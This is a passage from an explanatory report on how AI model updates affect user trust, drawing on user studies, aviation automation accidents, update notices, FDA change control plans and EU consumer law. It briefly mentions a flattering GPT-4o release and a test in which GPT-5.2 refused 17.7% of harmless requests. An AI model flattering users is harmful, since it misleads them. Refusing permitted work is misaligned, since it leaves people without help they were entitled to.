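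Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the evidence justified. The researchers calculated the correct change with Bayes' rule, treating a person's starting belief as a number of imagined past uses:

New belief = (imagined successes + real successes) ÷ (imagined uses + real uses)

Suppose a user believes that a model is right 95% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen 19 successes in 20 uses. An update then lowers its accuracy to 75%. After 20 more uses, of which 15 succeed, her belief should be (19 + 15) ÷ 40, or 85%, which is halfway to the new accuracy. If each of her adjustments is only half as large as it should be, she needs about 60 uses to get that far, which takes six weeks instead of two at ten uses a week.

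The delay affects what people do as well as what they believe, because participants decided whether to accept the AI's answers mainly by how accurate they thought it was. Their confidence in their own ability mattered less, although among people with the same beliefs about the AI, the more confident relied on it somewhat less. A user who overrates a new version will therefore probably keep accepting its answers for most of the time until the next release.

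The trivia experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* suggests a similar delay. Participants needed four to six sets of 12 questions to adjust, which would take five to seven weeks at ten uses a week. They were learning only how many questions the AI got right overall in four subjects, which is much easier than learning which questions it gets wrong.

Some errors have a much stronger effect than others. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) asked people to bet on whether a system's answers were correct, and showed them how confident the system was. A few answers with badly wrong confidence reduced users' trust and performance, and neither recovered easily. Users were more forgiving of correct answers given with low confidence than of wrong answers given with high confidence, although both cost them the same.

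This seems to conflict with the slow adjustment that Biswas and colleagues found, and with the weak response to failed diagrams in Anthis and colleagues' study. The kind of error may explain the difference. A confident wrong answer misleads users and also shows them that they can't rely on the system's confidence in other answers, so they have reason to react more strongly. If trust takes longer to recover than the time between releases, users may hold one version's confident errors against the next, even after the developer has fixed them.

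Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that one person can hold several mental models of the same system, one for each type of question. Expectations can still carry over between types, since people can rate a system differently at grammar and travel while one rating affects the other. Separate mental models could limit the damage from an update, because a user who sees a new version fail at travel planning can still trust it with grammar.

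None of these experiments replaced the AI with a new version, so they give only indirect evidence about trust after a release. People may carry over more trust between versions than between tasks, because the task and most of the name stay the same. Studies that follow the same people's reliance through several releases are hard to find, and the analysis of chat logs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 covered only one switch.

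### When old trust stays safe

If updates mostly remove errors, people don't need to relearn much. Answers they could safely accept from the old version will still be right, and their old caution leads only to some unnecessary checks. Under the CAJA payoffs, a player who kept her old rule after a compatible update earned 6% less than she could have, which is hardly a reason to worry about fast releases.

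OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 support this argument for tasks that a model used to do badly. unwire.hk reports that the new model scored 71.7% on the company's internal test of image understanding in ChatGPT, up from 47.4% for GPT-6. Someone who had stopped asking ChatGPT to read labels in photographs misses an improvement but is in no danger. She also loses little by continuing to check its answers, because a model that is wrong on more than a quarter of that test still needs checking.

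The argument is weaker for tasks the old version did well, because people stop checking those. Suppose the lawyer accepts answers unchecked when the error rate is below 2%, and her experience suggests that the old model's rate was 1%. If the update fixes none of the old errors, her trust remains justified only if it breaks fewer than about 1% of the answers she relied on. If the update fixes all of them, it can break up to 2%.

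Few of the measured updates would meet that standard. In Sheng and Lu's comparisons, every update broke at least 2.6% of the answers that the old version had got right. These were small models, and an update to a large model may break far fewer answers on tasks the model almost never fails. The lawyer can't tell from the provider's average scores which case applies to her contracts.

Users' old caution can also become wasteful as updates reduce a model's errors. If checking a contract takes five minutes, ten checks a week add up to about 20 hours over GPT-5.6 Sol's life. That time is well spent while the model errs on 5% of contracts, but it may be wasted after several updates have cut the rate to 0.5%. In CAJA, a player who still computed 20% of objects after Marvin's error rate had fallen to 5% would earn 3.2 cents a round instead of the 3.8 she could earn.

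So the lawyer can safely keep her old habits if the update breaks very few of the answers she no longer checks, and she loses little by keeping them if checking the other answers takes little time. A programmer whose tests run automatically meets the second condition, and the tests also catch most of the answers an update breaks. The lawyer meets neither condition reliably. She would do best to keep checking a sample of the answers she trusts, and to check more of them for a few weeks after each update.

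If she stays with one model until it is retired, she has to relearn less often, but each change is larger. OpenAI withdraws models that are two generations old, so she can skip the version in between. If each release broke 1% of the answers she relied on, and the second did not repair what the first had broken, she would face both sets of new errors at once. But she would have more time with each model, which helps most with tasks she does rarely.

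### How reliance research ages

Researchers who study trust in AI have the same problem as the lawyer, because the models they study can disappear before they publish. The trivia experiment took place in January 2023, and its AI teammates included versions of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the experiment and the paper's publication in June. If a similar study of GPT-5.6 Sol began on the model's release date and took as long, it would appear in December 2026, the month OpenAI plans to withdraw the model from ChatGPT.

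The results can go out of date along with the models. Participants who got no feedback expected too much of the AI, because the researchers had chosen AI teammates that were only as accurate as the human ones. The same expectation might be correct for a 2026 model. People have also had several more years to get used to chatbots, so new participants might start with different expectations.

Scripted systems partly avoid this problem. Biswas and colleagues wrote the AI's answers in advance, and Bansal and colleagues controlled Marvin's errors directly, so other researchers can repeat both experiments after any particular model has been retired. But scripted systems are less realistic. Their answers may not contain the kinds of mistakes people meet in current models, and a "typical" accuracy for travel planning may soon be too low. Findings about how people learn, such as their tendency to adjust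 half as much as they should, will probably last longer than findings about how much they trust a particular product.

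## Changed automation in aircraft and the retraining of pilots

Since the 1980s, when computers took over much of the flying on new airliners, researchers have studied how pilots learn to work with automated systems. Under aviation rules, some changes in an aircraft's behavior are also a reason to retrain pilots. Three accidents show what can happen when automation behaves differently from what crews expect.

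### Modes and automation surprise

An airliner's flight management system can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots direct it through modes, settings that determine how it carries out an instruction, so the same action can have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner that crashed at Bangalore after its pilot selected a lower altitude. The aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected earlier, so the new selection put it into a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the system ignores altitude limits in the programmed route. The pilot apparently did not realize he was so close to the earlier altitude. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

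Mode confusion means believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. It often leads to an automation surprise, an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot at once explain. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
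- The pilots' mental models have gaps.
- The displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next.

Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's movements, for example when it flies through an altitude where it should have leveled off. Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box briefly highlights each one.

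Sarter and Woods sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they still did not understand. Among pilots who had flown a similar computerized cockpit before, 42% were still surprised, compared with 72% of the others. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had had problems with the automation may have been more likely to reply.

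The survey also found a problem much like the one AI updates cause. Three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use at the same time, and 54 reports concerned entries the system rejected. Most often, pilots were trying to enter the altitude at which the aircraft had to cross a certain point, and the versions required different formats. The error message, "Invalid Entry", did not help them find the right one. This often happened when pilots were short of time, and in some cases it contributed to aircraft flying at the wrong altitude.

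### What experienced pilots did not know

In another study, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown computerized cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers added situations that are rare on ordinary flights and questioned the pilots during quiet periods.

One question was how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, if the pilot reduces power without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it pushes the engines back to takeoff power. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting it.

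| What the pilots had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| To disconnect the automatic throttle when aborting at 40 knots | 4 |
| All three ways to leave approach mode | 3 |
| Both engine-control messages to expect during takeoff | 5 |
| The altitude at which go-around mode becomes available before landing | 5 |

The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks in the flight. Most pilots handled routine tasks well, and routine flights rarely require anything else. They could also avoid modes they did not understand by using simpler ones. One told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A user who has worked with an AI system for a long time may likewise know it well only for the tasks she usually gives it.

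Sarter and Woods blame both weak feedback and gaps in pilots' mental models, and argue that each makes the other worse. If the displays don't show clearly what the automation is doing, pilots have to rely more on their mental models and learn less from experience that could correct those models. During a simulated approach, the researchers switched off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The related symbols disappeared from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice because nothing new appeared.

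The study supports this explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not compare different displays or training programs. The pilots also only described how they would abort a takeoff. If they had performed one, some might have noticed the throttles moving and held them back by hand, as two said they would.

### Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally pressed a lever that commands a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away. The table is based on the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

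| Seconds after the lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The engines gain power and the aircraft rises above its planned path |
| 13 | A pilot switches on both autopilots, which are now in go-around mode |
| 32 | The autopilots have turned the horizontal stabilizer as far nose-up as it can go |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots, but the stabilizer stays where it is |
| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling adds power, which pushes the nose up further |
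| 58 | The captain takes the controls |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground after stalling |

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and the elevators are movable panels on its rear edge. The first officer tried to resume the descent by pushing the control wheel forward, which moved the elevators. The autopilots were commanding a climb, so they turned the stabilizer the other way. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so the autopilots' movement eventually had more effect than his.

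The captain said within five seconds that the first officer had triggered the go-around lever, and later warned him twice that go-around mode was still on. But neither pilot managed to switch it off, which required choosing new modes for both horizontal and vertical flight. The captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, or may have thought the first officer had already left go-around mode. Or he may have learned from his years on the Boeing 747 that a pilot could overpower the autopilot by hand.

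The A300 itself may have encouraged the same belief. In some phases of an approach, pilots could help the autopilot by applying force to the control wheel, and the investigators suggest that the crew wrongly assumed this worked throughout the approach. The manual warned against pushing in go-around mode, but the investigators found the description hard to understand, and the warning did not correct what the crew had learned from use.

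Airbus had already designed a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the control wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. The first officer pushed against the autopilots for 31 seconds, and the aircraft was above that height the whole time. Airbus had classed the modification as "Recommended", not "Mandatory", and China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists both facts among the 12 factors that together caused the accident.

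With this update, the machine would have behaved as the crew apparently expected. The danger here came from keeping the old version, whereas in the hospital example it came from the new version, which surprised the doctor. An AI customer who pins a snapshot takes a similar risk, because she keeps the model's known faults along with its familiar behavior.

After the Nagoya crash, regulators made the modification mandatory. In August 1994 the French authority gave airlines 24 months to install it, and in November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered it within 60 days. China Airlines had finished by September 7. The investigators recommended better training, but wrote that routine training can prepare a crew only so far for an emergency, and also asked for a review of the automation's design. Learmount wrote in FlightGlobal that the crash finally led the FAA to set up a review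 of how crews and automation work together, which found that pilots often understood the automation poorly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors in this situation. It was therefore a compatibility measure, added so that pilots' learned habits would still work.

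MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS turned the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about 10 seconds to push the nose down. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the stabilizer from moving nose-down by pulling back on the control column, but this did not stop MCAS.

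HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the head of the Indonesian investigation as saying that neither the flight manual nor the training included information about MCAS. A pilot who already flew the 737 had no reason to think that a new system could move the stabilizer.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A recently installed sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to keep the aircraft level.

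The same aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight. That crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and finished the trip, so pilots without any knowledge of MCAS could survive the failure. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), they left an incomplete record of the fault, so nobody repaired it before the next flight, and the next crew did not benefit from what the first had learned.

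KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, listed nine contributing factors in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). One was that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Those guidelines allowed pilots about four seconds to recognize and counter a stabilizer that moved on its own. A US House of Representatives inquiry later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator.

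The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had tested these assumptions by simulating the unwanted stabilizer movement alone. But in both accidents, the faulty sensor also set off several warnings, including false airspeed warnings and a control column that shook as if the aircraft were about to stall. A pilot facing several unexplained alarms needs longer to find the cause than one who sees a single fault.

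Within about ten days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to switch off the stabilizer's electric motor if the stabilizer moved unexpectedly. Boeing then described MCAS to airlines. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346. A sensor had failed and MCAS had pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

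Investigators disagree about how much the second crew's performance contributed. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, while the US board argued that their report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines near takeoff power. Either way, a written notice had not given the crew the practice they needed. MCAS was not the only cause of the earlier accident. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* describes a presentation in which Indonesian investigators listed the crew's poor communication and manual flying among the causes. In addition, 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

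### Type ratings and differences training

A pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for a particular type of aircraft, to fly a large airliner. Versions that regulators consider similar enough can share one rating, so a pilot qualified on an earlier 737 can move to the MAX after differences training, which covers only what has changed.

In the United States, an FAA panel called a Flight Standardization Board sets the minimum level of this training for pilots of a new version. The manufacturer first lists the differences in design, systems and procedures, and pilots take part in tests that compare the versions. Each airline then builds its own course from the board's minimum and may require more.

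| Level | Training |
|---|---|
| A | Self-study, such as reading a bulletin or a revised manual page |
| B | Taught material, such as slides or a computer-based course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practice of maneuvers on a more complete training device |
| E | Training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft, usually with a new type rating |

The level of training is meant to depend on what the change requires of the pilot. A new position for a switch may need only a bulletin, while an unfamiliar emergency requires practice. But the board can grade only the differences it knows about, and much of what it knows comes from the manufacturer.

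The board assigned the MAX to Level B. Pilots who already flew the previous generation of 737 could qualify through a short computer-based course, without simulator training. The course did not mention MCAS.

### The cost of retraining

Simulator training is expensive for airlines, which have to pay for the simulator and take pilots off their normal flights. Pilots who are qualified on only one version of an aircraft are also harder to schedule. An aircraft that needs little retraining is therefore easier to sell. Woods and Sarter reported in 1998 that competition put great pressure on airlines to cut training, although their own research suggested that new automation gave pilots more to learn.

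Boeing made Level B training a goal for the MAX. According to the House inquiry, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The inquiry also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

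Boeing used MCAS to meet the MAX's handling requirements, and this evidence does not show that it created the system to avoid training. The commercial goal did affect how Boeing presented MCAS, and gave the company a reason to keep the MAX as close as possible to the older aircraft.

In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. The group believed that MCAS worked only in a narrow range of high-speed flight. By late 2016 the two pilots knew that Boeing had extended it to lower speeds, but they did not tell the group. The FAA therefore removed MCAS from its training report, and airlines' manuals also left it out. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the pilots, the only individual prosecutors charged.

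The MAX stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. When the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to both MCAS and pilot training. The new version of MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can correct with the control column. Pilots also had to practice in a full flight simulator before flying the aircraft again, which the Level B goal had been meant to avoid.

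### How far the comparison with AI updates holds

Pilots and AI users both learn what to expect from a system by using it, and those expectations can fail when someone changes the system. If the change is unannounced, they may have to work it out from its effects, as Claude Code's users had to in the spring of 2026 and the Lion Air pilots had to with far higher stakes. Companies in both industries also have reasons to describe a change as small, since customers who learn that they need to retest their prompts or retrain their staff may delay buying or look at a competitor.

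The MAX suggests a further risk for methods that train a new model to resemble the old one. MCAS made the aircraft feel familiar in normal use but introduced a new way for it to fail. A language model that keeps its predecessor's manner and most of its correct answers could give users less reason to look for new errors. This is only an analogy, and none of the studies of compatible training has tested it.

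The greatest difference between aircraft automation and language models is that engineers can write down what the aircraft's automation should do. Boeing could have explained in a few sentences of the manual when MCAS starts, how far it moves the stabilizer and when it starts again. Nobody can write a similar description of a language model's errors. Even with a full list of the test questions that a model no longer answers correctly after an update, a user would learn little about how the update affects her own work.

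The comparison with aircraft therefore works best for changes that a provider can specify, such as a lower default effort, a limit on answer length or a new rule for choosing between models. Anthropic could have described each of its deliberate Claude Code changes as precisely as an aircraft manual describes a mode. The comparison works much less well for new weights, because even the provider learns only part of what has changed.

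Pilots also have much more help in adapting than most chatbot users. Airlines train and test them regularly, and simulators let them practice rare failures safely. Most of those users have no training and first meet a chatbot's errors in their real work. An airline knows which version each of its pilots flies, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type. AI providers can see which accounts use a model, but they usually don't know which answers users have stopped checking.

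Changes to airliners are rare enough for regulators to study each one. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, longer than OpenAI kept any of its recent models in ChatGPT except GPT-4o. A review that long would outlast most language models, but most AI updates carry far less risk than changes to an airliner's flight controls and would not need one.

AI users are worse off than pilots in one respect, because a model's errors can be harder to notice. An aircraft that climbs when it should descend surprises its crew within seconds, but a wrong answer about a contract looks much like a right one, and the lawyer may not find out for months, if ever. Outdated trust in a language model can therefore do harm without any automation surprise. Aviation's research on better displays and faster recognition is of limited use where the user has nothing to notice.

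The accidents are a firmer guide to preparing people for a change that a company can describe. The Nagoya crew had a warning in their manual, and the Ethiopian crew had instructions written after the first MAX crash, but neither crew regained control. These are only two disasters, each with many causes, and nobody counts the flights on which a bulletin prevented an accident. Still, they suggest that reading about a change is not enough when people have to act quickly and against habit. A clear notice may be enough for a chatbot user who has time to check an answer.

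Differences training also shows why it is useful to grade changes by what they require of the user rather than by how much engineering they took. MCAS was a small addition to existing software, but it could call for an emergency response that pilots had never practiced. An AI company could likewise distinguish an update that only changes the tone of answers from one that adds errors in medical advice. Such a system is weak when the company that wants the lower grade controls the information used to assign it, as happened with the MAX.

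## Telling users about a change and letting them choose when it happens

Grading an update by what it requires of users helps only if they learn the grade in time to act on it. In 2019, Microsoft researchers published guidelines that advised designers of AI systems to update cautiously and notify users of changes. Mohanty and colleagues object that these guidelines offer little help in deciding what to include in the notice, such as test scores, new abilities or likely effects on a user's work. After watching people struggle to tell two models apart, they concluded that notifying users is not enough.

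### What a useful notice would contain

The phrase "improved reasoning" in a release note describes an average. It would have been true of the update to Qwen 3, even though the model got worse at law. Such a vague description can do more harm than saying nothing if it leads people to check less. General test results can also hide specific failures. Badagi and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks first on coding tests but consistently breaks the formatting rules of a financial company's software.

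A useful notice would list the kinds of task that got worse, with an example of each. The notice below is for the update in the invented readmission example.

| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| What changed | A new model replaced last year's version on March 3. |
| What got better | Younger patients: errors fell from 50 in 600 to none. |
| What got worse | Elderly patients: errors rose from none to 20 in 400. |
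| Example | The old model correctly rated an 81-year-old with heart failure as high risk. The new one rates him as low risk. |
| What to do | Judge elderly patients yourself. You can accept the predictions for younger ones. |
| How to go back | You can select the old model in the settings until June 3. |

A doctor who followed this notice and judged her elderly patients correctly would keep all 20 new errors from reaching them. She would also judge 400 patients herself instead of 600.

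To write such a notice, a developer has to run both versions on the same questions and count, for each kind of task, the ones that only the old version answers correctly. Some warnings will be false, because scores also vary by chance. Suppose the developer tests 100 kinds of task and flags each one whose score falls by more than chance alone would cause one time in 20. About five will be flagged even if the update changed nothing. Retesting the flagged kinds on new questions should remove nearly all the false warnings.

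The developer can report only on tasks it has thought to test. That may be enough for a system that predicts hospital readmission, but not for a general chatbot. A long list of regressions is easy to ignore, especially if a new one arrives every nine weeks. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that notices should describe effects on a user's work, such as faster decisions, instead of claiming "better accuracy".

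### Letting people compare the versions

Few experiments test whether an update notice improves people's reliance on an AI. The closest is *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), in which 280 participants each trained a simple software agent that moved around a grid, collecting colored balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, the participant corrected the agent's moves, and the software offered to replace it with the ready-made agent that best matched the corrections.

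One group got a text notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. Only 65% of this group's updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and could reject the update. One of these groups saw the board they had just corrected, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most.

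The choice of example made a large difference when an update lowered the average score. People who saw the board they had corrected made the right choice on 42.0% of these updates, so they accepted most of them. People who saw the most revealing board were right 72.7% of the time. The researchers had told participants that updates can make an agent worse, but this general warning did not protect the first group.

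Participants didn't prefer the more useful demonstration, however. Their overall satisfaction was about the same with both, and they found the familiar board more helpful for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent. A provider that chose its demonstrations by user ratings might pick the less useful one.

By the end, the agents of people who saw the most revealing board scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 in the notice-only group. This result supports letting people refuse an update once they have seen good evidence about it. The experiment does not show whether notices work, because the notice-only group could not refuse anything and no group received an update without a notice. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study as showing that a bare notice of an update can help restore trust after a failure, but restored trust is an advantage only if the update fixed the failure.

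The method would be harder to use with a chatbot. The researchers could find the most revealing board because they had a scoring rule for every board. A chatbot provider can find the requests on which two versions differ most, but often can't tell which answer is better. A single example can also mislead, since an agent that is worse on average may be better on the board where the difference is largest.

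### A trial of update notices

An extended version of the CAJA game could show whether update notices help. Players would first learn where the AI makes mistakes. Researchers would then randomly assign them to six groups, four of which would receive an update that is more accurate overall but makes new errors on objects where players trust the AI.

| Group | Does the AI change? | What players read |
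|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Nothing |
| 2 | No | "We have updated the AI." |
| 3 | Yes | Nothing |
| 4 | Yes | "We have updated the AI." |
| 5 | Yes | "The AI is now more accurate." |
| 6 | Yes | Which kinds of object it now gets wrong, with an example of each |

The second group is necessary because a notice might simply make people doubt everything. The researchers would record how many wrong answers players accept, how many right answers they reject, and how much they earn over the following rounds. If 60% of players who receive no notice accept the first new error they meet, the researchers would need about 170 players per group, or roughly 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. Repeating the update several times would show whether people stop reading the notices.

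### Version labels and pinning

A version label lets a user connect a run of bad answers to a particular change. It fails when the model changes but the label doesn't, as happened with GPT-4o. Many software developers number their releases so that a new first digit marks one that breaks compatibility. Under that rule, almost every language-model update would need a new first digit, because even the mildest update that Sheng and Lu measured got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. A label would be more informative if the provider also published the share of previously correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

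Labels are most useful when the old version is still available. The regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth disagreed about how its two face-recognition models differed, but they could choose whichever results suited the photograph.

Pinning is mostly available to developers, since ChatGPT subscribers can choose only among a few recent models. Providers eventually withdraw pinned snapshots, so pinning only delays an update.

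A customer who stays on an old version also misses the new one's improvements. In the worked example of an update from 80% to 85% accuracy, she avoids 12 new errors in every 100 answers but goes without 17 corrections. She gains by updating at once if her software uses every answer without checking it, but if she has learned which answers to trust, she may do better to wait until she has time to relearn.

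Updating takes work too. The company Tursio needs about two weeks to move its prompts to a new model. If a new model came out every nine weeks, a company that took that long to move to each one would spend about 12 weeks a year on the work. Skipping every second release would halve that, if each larger jump still took two weeks.

### Gradual release and rollback

In a gradual release, a provider sends a small share of requests to the new version, compares its results with the old version's, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad update can reach. It works well for catching faults that affect everyone. Detecting a fall in success from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 graded answers from each version, which a large provider could collect quickly.

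Faults that affect only one kind of task are much harder to find. If contracts make up one request in 1,000, the new version has to answer about 2.9 million requests before the provider has 2,900 answers about contracts, and someone has to grade those answers. User ratings are easier to collect but can mislead, since the flattering version of GPT-4o did well in a limited test with real users.

When a provider picks users at random to get an update early, they can't choose the timing, and they may not know about the change unless the provider tells them. An opt-in period avoids both problems. An accountant, for example, can keep using the familiar model until tax season ends, then run the same tasks on both versions. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than other users, so they may miss errors that would harm a beginner. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's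 promise that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and to the "alpha" testing phase that OpenAI promised after the flattery episode, if that phase relies on volunteers.

Rolling everyone back to the old version stops new errors but does not correct the answers they have already accepted. A lawyer who reviewed 30 contracts with a faulty version needs to know when the fault was present and what kind of errors it caused so that she can recheck the contracts. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults gave these details, but not until weeks after the faults began.

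A rollback is also an update, so it can disrupt users who have got used to the new version. Few will have done so after three days, as with the flattering GPT-4o, but after several months many will have, and new customers will never have used the old version. Providers therefore have a strong reason to look hardest for faults in the first days after a release.

### Medical devices that change after approval

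US regulators have already had to decide what users should know about changing AI systems in medicine. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new authorization from the FDA, the Food and Drug Administration. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorized both, it can make the planned changes without applying again. The plan has three parts:

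- A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The method for developing and testing each change, including the results that a new version has to achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks.

In guidance for AI devices finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends that manufacturers warn users in the labeling that software updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, manufacturers should add a description of the change and a summary of current performance. They should also explain how they will inform users, for example through new instructions or a version history. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these recommendations. According to the journal article *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the aim is for users to know how the device performs before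 and after a change.

The guidance is not binding, but the law allows the FDA to require such labeling, as well as notification if a device does not work as intended after a change. A manufacturer that departs from its authorized plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the product. The FDA also expects manufacturers to consider groups of patients, including age groups, when they test a change, which could reveal a problem like the one in the readmission example.

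One product updated in this way is Fibresolve, which analyzes chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues compared both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
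|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without the disease whom it classified correctly (of 217) | 188 | 191 |

The versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight answers and got two wrong that the old version had right. It kept 220 of the old version's 222 correct answers, a compatibility score of 0.99. Both patients it newly got wrong had thin-slice scans, the kind the product is meant for. The score is probably high partly because version 2 contains the old model and combines its output with that of a second network. When a patient's lung-function measurement is missing, version 2 uses the old model alone.

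A hospital that refused this update would have avoided two new errors but missed eight corrections. However, the plan set a lenient standard, requiring only evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 at either task. Given the test's precision, a version that missed about four more of the 83 patients with the disease would probably have passed. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

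Most AI devices do not have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorized in 2024 (17%) had one. The rules apply only to software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, so they don't cover a general chatbot merely because people ask it about their health.

### The right to leave under EU law

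Consumers in the European Union have a broader but weaker protection. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) applies to digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. If the company wants to change the service by more than it needs to in order to keep it in line with the contract, it has to meet four conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
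- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company informs her of the change clearly.
- If the change harms her access or use in more than a minor way, the company tells her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, what will change and when. It also tells her that she can end the contract or, if the company offers this, keep the old version.

The consumer then has 30 days to leave free of charge, counting from the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the company lets her keep the unchanged service at no extra cost. Article 19 therefore gives providers a reason to offer consumers something like version pinning.

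In a lecture on the German version of the duty to inform, the legal scholar Bauermeister (2025) notes that it covers improvements as well as changes for the worse, but applies only to contracts between businesses and consumers. A company that builds a product on a hosted model is therefore not covered and has to rely on pinning the model version.

Users have tried to apply the article to a chatbot. In March 2026 the #keep4o campaign published its *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide*, which explains how subscribers in 29 countries can object to the removal of GPT-4o. It advises them to complain first to OpenAI and then to their national European Consumer Centre, which offers free but voluntary mediation. The guide points to the 15 days' notice and to Altman's statement in October 2025 that OpenAI had no plan to retire the model. It also cites an automatically scored test in which GPT-5.2 refused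 17.7% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 4.0%. The guide does not report the result of any complaint.

The campaigners' case has several weaknesses. Their template letter asks OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or refund part of the subscription, but Article 19 lets consumers end the contract and does not entitle them to the old model. The article does not specify how many days count as "reasonably in advance" or what makes a harm "minor". If the 30 days ran from GPT-4o's withdrawal on February 13, they ended on March 15, and the guide does not mention this deadline. The right to end the contract also adds little for someone who pays monthly and can already cancel.

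Article 19 requires a company to describe the "features" of a change, but a notice that one model will replace another might be enough. The article does not explicitly require a list of tasks that the new model does worse, so a company may follow it without telling users what they most need to know.

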